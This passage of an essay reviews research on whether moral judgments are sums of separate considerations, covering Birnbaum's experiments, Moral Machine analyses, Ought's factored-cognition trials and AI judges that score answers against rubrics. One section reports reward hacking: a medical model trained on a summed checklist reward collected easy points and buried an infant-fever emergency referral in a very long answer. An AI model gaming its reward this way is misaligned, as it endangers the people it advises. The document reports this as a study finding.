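Birnbaum (1972) used this design in *Morality Judgments* with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. First, 81 students rated 16 bad deeds one at a time. On a nine-point scale where low numbers are worse, keeping a dime found in a telephone booth scored 8.79, pocketing a tip left for the waitress scored 4.85, and poisoning a neighbour's barking dog scored 1.95. Then 100 other students judged how wrong it would be to do both deeds in each of 25 pairs, and another 38 judged 64 pairs, twice each.

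This is close to Ana's procedure, because Birnbaum tried to reconstruct one group's judgments of the wholes from the judgments of another group that had seen only the parts. The attempt nearly worked. The additive predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.94 and 0.95, so they accounted for roughly 90% of the variation.

But the lines on the graph were not parallel, and this was true for 85 of the 100 students individually. When one deed was very bad, it made less difference how bad the other one was. Pairs of very unequal deeds were also rated worse than the sum predicted, as if the worse deed counted for more. When Birnbaum added a term for the gap between the two deeds, the squared errors fell by more than half.

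We saw with Moore's example of beauty that rescaling can remove some interactions. Birnbaum checked whether this one appeared only because the students had run out of room at the bottom of the scale. The interaction remained when he left out the two worst deeds, when he gave the second group a scale with more room at the bad end, and when he rescaled the ratings mathematically.

The high correlations are therefore weaker evidence for addition than they seem. Birnbaum points out that any rule in which each deed counts would produce a high correlation. A sum can predict people's ratings well even if people are not adding.

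Birnbaum could not tell why the lines diverged. A deed might change its value alongside another deed, it might keep its value but receive a different weight, or people might respond to the gap between the deeds. The disagreement between Moore and Dancy is similar, since the totals alone could not show whether the parts had changed.

The pattern also appears outside morality. Birnbaum (2021), in *Multiattribute judgment*, asked people whether they would accept a new COVID-19 vaccine, given its price, risks and effectiveness. Again, an additive model fitted their judgments poorly, and so did a model that averages with fixed weights. A model that gives extra weight to the worst piece of information fitted better. This somewhat supports Dancy's view that moral and other reasons work alike, at least as people handle them.

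### Adding or averaging?

The average of two numbers is half their sum, so an experiment in which everyone judges exactly two deeds cannot distinguish averaging from adding. The experimenter has to vary how many pieces of information people receive.

Hommers, Lewand and Ehrmann examined this in *Testing the moral algebra of two Kohlbergian informers* (2012), using the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his wife, and a second dilemma about a selfish act. They told people the man's thoughts about the risk to himself, to society, or both, and asked how many months in prison he deserved. An averaging model fitted the answers. In separate work on blame, Hommers found that people also average intent and damage, and that making amends affects their judgments more than the harm does.

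Averaging can make a deed seem to change its valence even when its value stays the same. Suppose a small favour is worth +1. For someone whose only other deed is worth −4, the favour raises the average to −1.5, but for someone whose only other deed is worth +5, it lowers the average to +3. If the values were summed instead, the favour would raise both people's ratings by 1.

This makes sense for judging what someone is like, because a small favour is weak evidence of great goodness, but it makes no sense for judging how much good they have done. So the overall question matters as well as the subquestions, and a procedure that judged acts the way people judge character could misjudge an act like Ana's.

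The difference also bears on how people weigh good deeds against bad ones. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on this. Riskey and Birnbaum (1974) found that the worst deed dominates people's judgment and that good deeds only partly make up for it. Johnson and Ahn (2021) found that a large good act offsets little more than a small one.

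Zhang and colleagues tested ten AI models on a similar question. The models first compared people described by a single act and chose who was morally better. The researchers used these choices to rate each of 229 acts, much as chess players are rated from their game results. The models then compared people described by two acts. Across 160 such descriptions, the sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variance in the people's ratings.

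The sum failed in a consistent direction. Someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong was rated 35 points higher on average than someone with two minor virtues, though the sums were nearly equal. All ten models showed this pattern. The effect is modest, since under the usual chess rating formula a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of the time. When 25 people judged five such comparisons, they were divided, while all the models favoured the same side. That is too few people and comparisons to establish a difference between people and models, but the result is a reason not to treat the models as substitutes for human judges.

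### Fifteen million choices about a driverless car

The largest dataset comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a driverless car should spare if it had to kill one of two groups. It collected about forty million decisions from over two hundred countries. The pedestrians included men, girls, doctors, criminals and dogs, and could be crossing legally or illegally.

The team behind the website built its dilemmas around six contrasts: humans and animals, young and old, fit and fat, female and male, high and low status, and more and fewer lives. They analysed the choices with conjoint analysis, a method from market research that estimates a separate effect for each attribute. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (Goel, Das and Chopra, 2026) estimated similar effects from a small neural network trained on these choices. Including a pregnant woman in a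 group made the network 12 percentage points more likely to save it than a group of the same size without one. Including a girl raised the probability by 9 points, and including a criminal lowered it by 10.

The minus sign for the criminal means that a criminal's life counts less toward saving the group than another pedestrian's would, not that it counts against saving the group.

An average effect can also hide a change of valence. In the earlier table for Ben's outing, his pleasure improves matters by 2 if the neighbour is not distressed and worsens them by 2 if she is. The average effect is zero, so someone who knew only the average would conclude that his pleasure does not matter.

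Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, tested more directly whether judgments add up feature by feature. They used the 15.2 million decisions in which the car was empty and both groups were pedestrians. Their additive models gave each character a fixed value, subtracted fixed penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, or did both. They compared these models with a neural network that could learn any combination of features, and tested each model on dilemmas not used to train it.

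| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Characters only | 71.9% |
| Characters and penalties | 75.6% |
| The same, with added contrasts such as humans against animals | 76.4% |
| The same, with combinations of two or three features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The plain additive model with characters and penalties is only 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the network. Guessing would be right half the time, so the additive model achieves over 95% of the network's improvement over guessing. It has 22 adjustable numbers, compared with more than 3,000 in the network, and it predicted better with small amounts of data.

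No model could do much better than this, because people who face the same dilemma disagree. Someone who always predicted the majority's choice would be right 80.4% of the time. That figure is slightly too high, because Agrawal and colleagues used the same choices to determine the majority and to test the predictions.

Still, 1.2% of 15.2 million is about 183,000 choices, and the errors are not spread evenly. In one dilemma, the car could kill a person who was crossing illegally or swerve and kill an animal that was crossing legally. Of the 2,541 people who judged it, 30% chose to kill the person. The network predicted 27%, but the additive model predicted 70%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between a person and an animal.

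Agrawal and colleagues corrected this by adding a feature for dilemmas that set humans against animals. The model still took a weighted sum, but telling whether the new feature was present required knowing who was on both sides of the road, not just looking at one pedestrian. As with Schwarz's proposals, better features preserve addition, but whoever identifies them has to see more of the case.

Much of the larger loss in a more recent comparison may come from features its linear model left out, not from adding up the ones it had. *ConjointNet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, reported 71.9% for a linear model and 78.9% for a neural network on nearly the same data. Agrawal and colleagues got exactly 71.9% from characters alone, so the linear model in *ConjointNet* may also have left out swerving and crossing signals.

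Goel and colleagues' network was right 77% of the time on a different subset of the data. They also worked out a weight for each character from the network's choices and used the weights to score both groups in 350,000 test dilemmas. The network favoured the group with the higher score 92% of the time, whereas always picking the more common answer would have matched the scores 78% of the time. So the network behaved much like a weighted sum, even though it could have combined the features in other ways.

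These figures do not mean that Ana's assistants would be right 76% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues fitted their weights to millions of verdicts on whole cases, whereas the assistants have to supply weights without seeing any. Birnbaum's experiment is a better guide to how the assistants would do, because his values came from people who judged each deed alone. The Moral Machine's cases also contain hardly any of the considerations that Dancy worries about, so a sum should do well on them. They involve no promises, motives or consent, and a pedestrian's life always counts in favour of sparing that pedestrian's group.

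A good fit between an additive model and people's judgments also doesn't show that people reach those judgments by adding. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of how people decide who should receive a kidney, warns that a model can be easy to interpret without matching how people decide, and that neural networks process information differently from people, however well they predict people's decisions.

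### What the sum missed

Agrawal and colleagues found three further interactions by looking for dilemmas where the additive model's predictions differed from the network's. They preferred this to comparing the model with people's raw choices, where the largest discrepancies were often noise. For example, 99% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats in one dilemma, while at most 26% chose to kill the humans in 44 similar dilemmas. The researchers then tested the three interactions in new experiments with about 2,000 people.

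One concerned children. Suppose a girl is on one side of the road and an old woman is on the other, and we add a woman to each side. In a sum, the two additions cancel out. People did treat the two dilemmas alike when the girl's side was crossing legally, but when it was crossing illegally, they were generally less willing to save it if it included an adult. They apparently excused children for breaking the rules but did not excuse a group with an adult in it. (The researchers had predicted a difference in four comparisons and found it in three.)

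Another concerned criminals, whom people saved at rates 11% to 28% lower than other humans when the choice was between a human and a dog. The model already included a low value for criminals, but it also needed an exception so that the general preference for humans over animals didn't apply to them.

The last concerned crossings without a signal, where it was unclear whether the pedestrian was crossing legally. If the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, people treated that pedestrian as about halfway between someone crossing legally and someone crossing illegally. If it was heading for a man or a fat person, they treated that pedestrian almost as if they were crossing illegally.

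The first of these interactions is easy to defend, since an adult should have known better. The treatment of criminals is more doubtful, and hardly anyone would argue that fit people deserve the benefit of the doubt and fat people do not. A model that includes this last interaction predicts people's judgments better, but a model that ignores it may well give better moral advice, because when people's judgments differ from a sum of separate features, the judgments are sometimes wrong.

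### Weights, words and reversals

In all three experiments, a consideration's weight changed but its valence did not. Crossing illegally always counted against a group, but it counted more against some groups than others. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, reviews other effects of this kind. People's intentions increase the blame they receive for bad behaviour more than the praise they receive for good behaviour. Lack of control over an outcome sharply reduces blame for harm but does not reduce praise for help in the same way. Findings like these are a problem for theories that give each consideration a fixed weight, but Ross could accept all of them.

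The wording of a description can also change a judgment when the facts stay the same. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral judgment as categorization (MJAC)*, give the example of calling the same kind of event a "massacre of innocent civilians" or "collateral damage". Few people would say on reflection that the deaths matter less under the second name. An experimenter who changes the facts and the wording together can mistake an effect of the wording for an interaction between the facts.

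Context can be more useful than this when it brings a relevant fact to mind. McHugh and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were quicker to confirm that basketballs float after reading about someone using one when a boat sank than after reading about a worn basketball. They already knew that basketballs float, but only the sentence about the boat made that fact relevant. Similarly, an assistant asked about promises without any context may know that coercion matters but not think of it.

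There is much less evidence that a consideration changes its valence. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) might seem to provide some. The study collected judgments from 101 people on 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six kinds of act, such as stealing, lying out of self-interest and killing to protect someone. The same kind of act drew blame in some scenarios and support in others. For instance, when a farmer shot a stranger walking towards his barn late at night, 59% of those who judged the case supported him and only 18% blamed him.

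But those are verdicts on whole acts, which an atomist also expects to change. The killing may have counted against the farmer as much as before, while the apparent threat counted more in his favour. The researchers also deliberately chose ambiguous cases, so we cannot tell from their results how often verdicts change in ordinary life.

Cushman (2008) offers a better candidate. Suppose Ben tries to burn down his neighbour's shed, but his matches are damp. That night, lightning burns it down. Cushman found that when someone tries and fails to cause harm, people blame and punish them less if something else then causes the harm than if it never happens. Harm normally increases blame, but here it reduces it.

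A reply like Hooker's would be that harm increases Ben's blame only if he caused it, and he did not cause this fire. That explains why the fire does not add to his blame, but not why it reduces it. Cushman suggests that people use two processes. In one, they start from the harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, they start from the act and consider the person's state of mind. Perhaps people let Ben off in the first process because they find that lightning caused the fire. The reversal in how people judge seems real, but it is hard to see why lightning should make Ben less guilty, so it is poor evidence that moral reasons themselves change valence.

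To test Dancy's examples directly, researchers would ask people to rate all four versions of Ben's outing from the earlier table and check whether his pleasure improves the ratings in one column and worsens them in the other. None of the experiments above did this for a pleasure, or compared a free promise with a forced one in the same way.

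## What happens when people or AI models judge in pieces?

Most psychologists who study moral judgment ask people about whole cases and then check whether the answers can be explained as a sum of separate factors. A few researchers have instead made people or AI models answer in pieces. Most of their experiments concern reading comprehension, film reviews, general knowledge and medical advice rather than ethics, so we cannot use them to test whether Dancy is right about promises and pleasures. But they do show how judging in pieces goes wrong in practice, and sometimes by how much.

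### Ninety seconds at a time

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations. In six of them, the participants worked together on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each person usually had ninety seconds to take notes, ask a subquestion or reply before someone else took over.

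Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one or two hours, so the participants finished only a few. Ought thought the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, and concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Ought also suspected that the time limit made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting how much text each person could read and write.

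In a parallel experiment, people worked on programming puzzles in relay. Each person spent ten minutes on a puzzle and left notes for the next. They solved four of the 40 puzzles in 281 attempts. Some of them could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so we can't tell how many failures came from splitting the work.

### When each step looks acceptable

Ought then changed the task from answering questions in pieces to checking an expert's argument in pieces. Ought (2020) used Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert picked quotations that cast doubt on these steps. Each participant estimated how likely the conclusion of a single step was, and was meant to see only that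 step, not the review or the rest of the argument. The argument passed only if every step passed, so a strong step could not make up for a weak one, as it could if the steps' scores were added together.

The study covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments and the most favourable settings, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and two other settings were right 59% and 55% of the time. Participants also disagreed widely about the same steps.

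Under one of the less favourable settings, nine false claims passed. One was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which does sound like teenagers. But the reviewer meant immature adults, and mentioned elsewhere that one of them was a college graduate. In the general pattern Ought describes, a claim is more than 60% likely given a quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the whole review.

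This resembles Dancy's example of a drug that makes blue things look red. The quotation is good evidence until you learn something else that makes it hardly evidence at all. The experts who wrote rebuttals often knew what was missing but could not fit it into a quotation of about 200 characters, because the relevant remarks were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000.

Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Participants accepted the step from these to the main claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Nobody had established what the excitement was about, much as nobody in Ana's case had asked what Ben took pleasure in.

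The procedure also rejected 12 true claims. One involved a review that praised a film through a paragraph about its heroine's bad week. Ought observes that the paragraph is positive as a whole, although no single sentence in it reveals much about the film's quality. This is consistent with Moore's principle that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts.

Ought hoped to move on to arguments five levels deep and claims about whole collections of books. Instead it started building Elicit, an AI research assistant, which became a separate company in 2023. Neither set of experiments had covered moral questions.

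### Keeping a hint away from the answer

Language models made splitting much easier to test. At Anthropic, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues gave a model 1,200 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and elementary science (*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, 2023). They wanted its written reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. In one test, they added something irrelevant that might sway the model, such as a user's suggestion that a particular answer is right, and measured how much its accuracy changed.

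| Method | Correct answers | Change in accuracy with a misleading context |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once, after seeing examples | 79.7% | −10.5 points |
| Reason step by step | 86.0% | −11.3 points |
| Split into subquestions, answered in one context | 85.6% | −16.0 points |
| Split into subquestions, answered in separate contexts | 81.8% | −3.6 points |

The last two rows show the effects of splitting and isolation separately. Splitting the question while keeping everything in view lowered accuracy by 0.4 points compared with step-by-step reasoning and made the model easier to mislead. Answering in separate contexts lowered accuracy by a further 3.8 points but made the model much harder to mislead. It also made the final answer depend more on the written reasoning. When the researchers inserted mistakes into that reasoning, the answer changed 33.6% of the time, compared with 9.6% for ordinary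 step-by-step reasoning.

Isolation therefore produces both the gain and most of the loss. An assistant who sees only a subquestion misses both the misleading hints and the helpful facts elsewhere in the original question. In trivia questions, perhaps little of the missing context matters, which would explain why isolation did so little harm. In a case like Ana's, the missing context includes the purpose of the trip. The model that gave the final answer in this study also saw the original question and the subanswers together, so it could notice a problem that adding up the subanswers would not reveal.

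### Checking what an answer says and what it leaves out

Developers now often use one AI model to judge the answers of another. The judge can give a single overall verdict or score separate criteria. Scoring criteria separately is meant to limit the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises the marks on others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows earlier advice to judge criteria separately for this reason. Separate scores also show where a judge goes wrong. In *Autorubric* (2026), AI judges identified 70% of the cases of brevity but only 14% of the cases of verbosity, a difference that an overall score would have hidden.

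Whether splitting makes the verdict more accurate depends on what gets split. Xinran Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had AI judges decide whether an answer was fully supported by a reference text, partly supported or unsupported. An answer that was correct but incomplete counted as partly supported. In one set of 200 questions, half the answers were complete and half left out part of the reference. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

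| What the judge did | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Listed the claims in the answer and checked each one | 56.5% |
| Judged the answer as a whole | 72.0% |
| Listed the claims in the reference and looked for each one in the answer | 93.3% |

The judge could see both texts every time, so missing context does not explain the differences. Addition does not explain them either. A judge who checks every claim in an answer may find them all correct and never look for what the answer omits. Going through the reference makes the judge look for those omissions. The methods ranked in the same order for the other judges that Zhang tried with all three.

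On questions where the wrong answers were popular misconceptions, checking the answer claim by claim worked at least as well as judging it as a whole. The comparison also depends on the grading standard, since claim-by-claim checking did better than the overall verdict when Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and was more forgiving about omissions. The study covers factual answers, but it bears on the choice of moral subquestions, because someone can ask sensible questions about everything they are shown and still never ask the one that would change the verdict.

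### "My baby has a fever"

Adding up separate judgements is easier to study when developers use checklists to train a model. The model produces answers, an AI judge checks them against a list of criteria, and training pushes the model towards answers that score higher. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of turning a checklist into a score, using questions from medicine and science. In one, the judge assessed each criterion separately and a formula took a weighted sum. In the other, the judge read the whole checklist and gave one rating. The single rating gave the best results overall, and the researchers warned that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". Using a checklist still helped, improving scores on a medical test by up to 31% in relative terms over training with a judge that rated answers without one.

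*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) isolates the effect of addition more carefully. The researchers trained a small model to give medical advice and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the model's score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is its score on criteria that doctors wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers then changed how they combined the training criteria but kept their wording the same.

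| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups of criteria, where a group counts only if all its criteria hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

When its reward was a sum of separate scores, the model learned to collect easy points. Asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in a long text. The researchers could see this incentive before any training. Naming a relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

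Answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length does not explain the damage. Changing the weights did not help either. Combining the same criteria differently did help, but it recovered only about a third of the loss. The overall score recovered 10.7 of the 28.1 points. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to the addition that still takes place between groups. That cannot be the full explanation, because a version with a single group, which leaves nothing to add, reached only 36.9. Something about training on these checklists lowers appropriateness even without a sum. In writing tasks, however, training with a sum made the answers more appropriate.

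When considerations are added up, one can compensate for another whether or not it should. Ben's enjoyment made up for the neighbour's distress, just as a reminder to drink water can make up for a missed emergency. Ana's assistants were not trying to earn points, but a developer who trained a model to maximise sums like hers would have a worse problem, because the model would learn which considerations are easiest to supply.

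*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a remedy much like Dancy's enablers. It links the criteria in a checklist, so that one criterion earns credit only to the extent that the criteria it depends on are met. For example, clear instructions for taking a drug would earn little credit if the drug was wrong. The researchers report that linked criteria performed better than independent ones in several specialised fields, but these results don't show how well the method would work on moral questions.

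### Weights that change with the prompt

Other systems still add up separate scores but let the weights vary. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced one such system, ArmoRM, which is a reward model. Reward models score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. According to *reward-lens* (2026), ArmoRM rates an answer on 19 criteria, and a separate network sets the weight of each criterion based on the user's prompt. ArmoRM scored 89.0 out of 100 on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models give the better of two answers a higher score.

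*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) distinguishes weighting criteria from choosing the rule that combines them. ArmoRM adapts the weights but leaves the rule largely unchanged. This is roughly how Berker reads Ross.

Weights can vary with context without ever changing sign. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes ideal weights that depend on the prompt and on the answers being compared. A weight can fall to almost zero when its criterion is irrelevant, but it can never be negative. In Dancy's terms, the context can disable a criterion but not reverse it. That would deal with Ana's promise, but it would deal with Ben's pleasure only if someone first split pleasure into innocent and malicious kinds. *Learning What Matters* (2026) goes a little further for models that judge answers about images, by predicting which of 21 criteria are relevant in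 each case before scoring and weighting them.

All of these systems use context, through a component that reads the whole prompt and sets the weights, much as one person might read Ana's entire file and tell the assistants what to count. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) gives some idea of how much context helps. When six reward models received information about a user's values or preferred style, their accuracy in predicting which answer the user would prefer rose by 12.11% in aggregate. The study involved values, but it tested predictions of what a particular user would like, not judgments about what anyone ought to do.

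### Checklists for moral reasoning

*MoReBench* tests moral reasoning by adding up expert criteria for each dilemma. The criteria fall into five groups, one of which covers whether the reasoning explains how different considerations interact. On average, the reasoning of 14 models from 2025 satisfied 48% of the criteria in that group, the lowest of the five, and 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice.

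Much of the shortfall may come from how the experts phrased the criteria. Zhu and Lazar had AI models rewrite the 44% of criteria that were too closely tied to one line of argument, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. They conclude that models reason better about morality than the original scores suggest. I think we should also read the new scores with some caution, because the rewritten criteria were easy, and we learn little about any model from criteria that nearly all of them meet. Two small models both met 3,780 of the 4,581 rewritten criteria that earn points.

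A high total also does not show that a verdict is right. For *MoReBench*, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions about the same 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. The test is meant to reward good reasoning on either side, so its scores cannot show whether splitting a dilemma leads to the wrong answer. Zhu and Lazar likewise say that checklists like these cannot test whether a recommendation fits the weighing that came before it.

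Moral reasoning can be given more structure without hiding any of the dilemma. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) had four models work through a dilemma in five parts, including who is affected, what might follow and what is uncertain, before recommending anything. The models could see the whole dilemma throughout. Under 1% of their answers mentioned at most one affected party, compared with up to 31% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The study did not measure whether the verdicts improved.

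The study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to comparing split and unsplit moral judgment. It compared models' ratings of single acts with their ratings of people who had done two of them. The same models judged both, and the descriptions left nothing out, so the departures from a sum come from how the models combine acts. Besides giving extra weight to extreme virtue, the models rated someone with two minor wrongs above someone with one extreme wrong and a minor virtue. The differences between their ratings of people were also about 11% smaller than the sums implied, even after the researchers corrected for distortion in their method by running it on an artificial judge that always adds.

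But the two acts in each description were unrelated, so neither explained, excused or corrupted the other in the way that Ben's reason for wanting a lift corrupts Ana's promise. The study therefore tests addition under conditions that favour it, and does not test disablers.

### Stealing medicine for a dying child

Some studies do add facts that might reverse a moral judgment. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models accounts of personal conflicts and added cues, such as the narrator condemning himself or saying that others blamed him. Self-criticism tended to make the models blame the narrator more, and attempts at self-justification backfired. The researchers acknowledge that these changes could be reasonable, because a confession is evidence, or could show that the models are easily swayed. A test of disablers would have to change a fact whose moral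 relevance is clear.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tests models' internal components with 73 pairs of short phrases that end in "is morally", so that the next word gives the verdict. One example is stealing medicine for a dying child, which a model may call justified, though stealing is usually wrong. All 14 models studied had components that carry the difference between the two phrases in a pair. Copying a component's output from one phrase to the other shifted the answer. The results don't establish whether such a component responds to moral content, to any kind of evaluation, or just to the word "morally".

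These pairs record only verdicts, like the judgments about the farmer who shot a stranger, so even a clear result would not support Dancy over Ross.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tests whether a model represents a dilemma as a combination of simpler moral concerns. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity for each of several concerns, and another for each of 15 kinds of dilemma in which two concerns conflict. If a dilemma's direction were just a mixture of the directions for its two concerns, it would score 1 on their measure. The average was 0.118, compared with 0.044 for pairs of concerns unrelated to the dilemma. So the separate concerns account for some of the model's representation of a dilemma, but not most of it. This is suggestive, but a direction that distinguishes dilemmas from neutral text may not be what the model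 uses to reach a verdict.

### An experiment with disablers

No study seems to have compared verdicts on the same moral cases judged whole and judged in pieces, though such an experiment would not be hard to run.

An experiment would start from pairs of cases that differ in one fact. In one pair, Ana promises to lend Ben her car, either freely or because he has threatened her. In another, she has a book that either belongs to Ben or that he stole from a library. A separate panel would judge every case first, and the researchers would keep only the pairs where nearly everyone agrees that the changed fact changes the verdict. They would also need pairs that differ in an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the car, because otherwise a method that changed its verdict in response to any difference would get a perfect score. A third group of pairs would add a strong opposing reason, such as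 Ana needing the car to take someone to hospital. This also reverses the verdict, but her promise still gives her a reason to lend Ben the car, and she owes him an apology.

People or models would then judge each case in one of these ways:

- **Whole:** one judge reads the case and gives a verdict.
- **Context-free:** assistants answer fixed subquestions, such as how much a promise counts, without seeing the case.
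- **Follow-up:** assistants start from the same subquestions but can ask for further facts before answering.
- **Fully informed:** assistants answer the same subquestions after reading the whole case.

For each of the last three, a formula would add up the answers, and a judge who sees only the subquestions and answers would separately decide.

We already know that judges cannot reliably get both cases in a pair right by answering fixed subquestions that never mention the disabler. It would be more useful to measure how often someone who writes new subquestions for each case, without knowing which fact the researchers changed, asks about that fact.

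The other comparisons would show where the errors come from. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and a method succeeds on a pair only if both verdicts are right. With invented figures, judging each case whole might succeed on 95 pairs, fully informed assistants whose answers are added up on 80, and the same assistants on 92 when a judge combines their answers. Addition would then account for 12 of the 15 extra failures compared with judging whole. If assistants who had to ask follow-up questions to get the context succeeded on 70 pairs with a judge, having to ask would account for the 22 additional failures.

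To test Dancy's view of reasons as well as the verdicts, the researchers would also ask whether Ana's promise gives her any reason at all to lend the car. On Dancy's view, it gives her no reason when Ben threatened her but does give her one when someone needs to go to hospital, although she may refuse Ben in both cases. The researchers could also use matched non-moral cases, such as Ought's misleading quotations. If splitting did equal damage there, the problem would be judging without context, not anything special about ethics.

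The cases would have to vary in length, because follow-up questions matter most when the file is hundreds of pages long and the threat appears in one email that nobody has told the assistants to look for.
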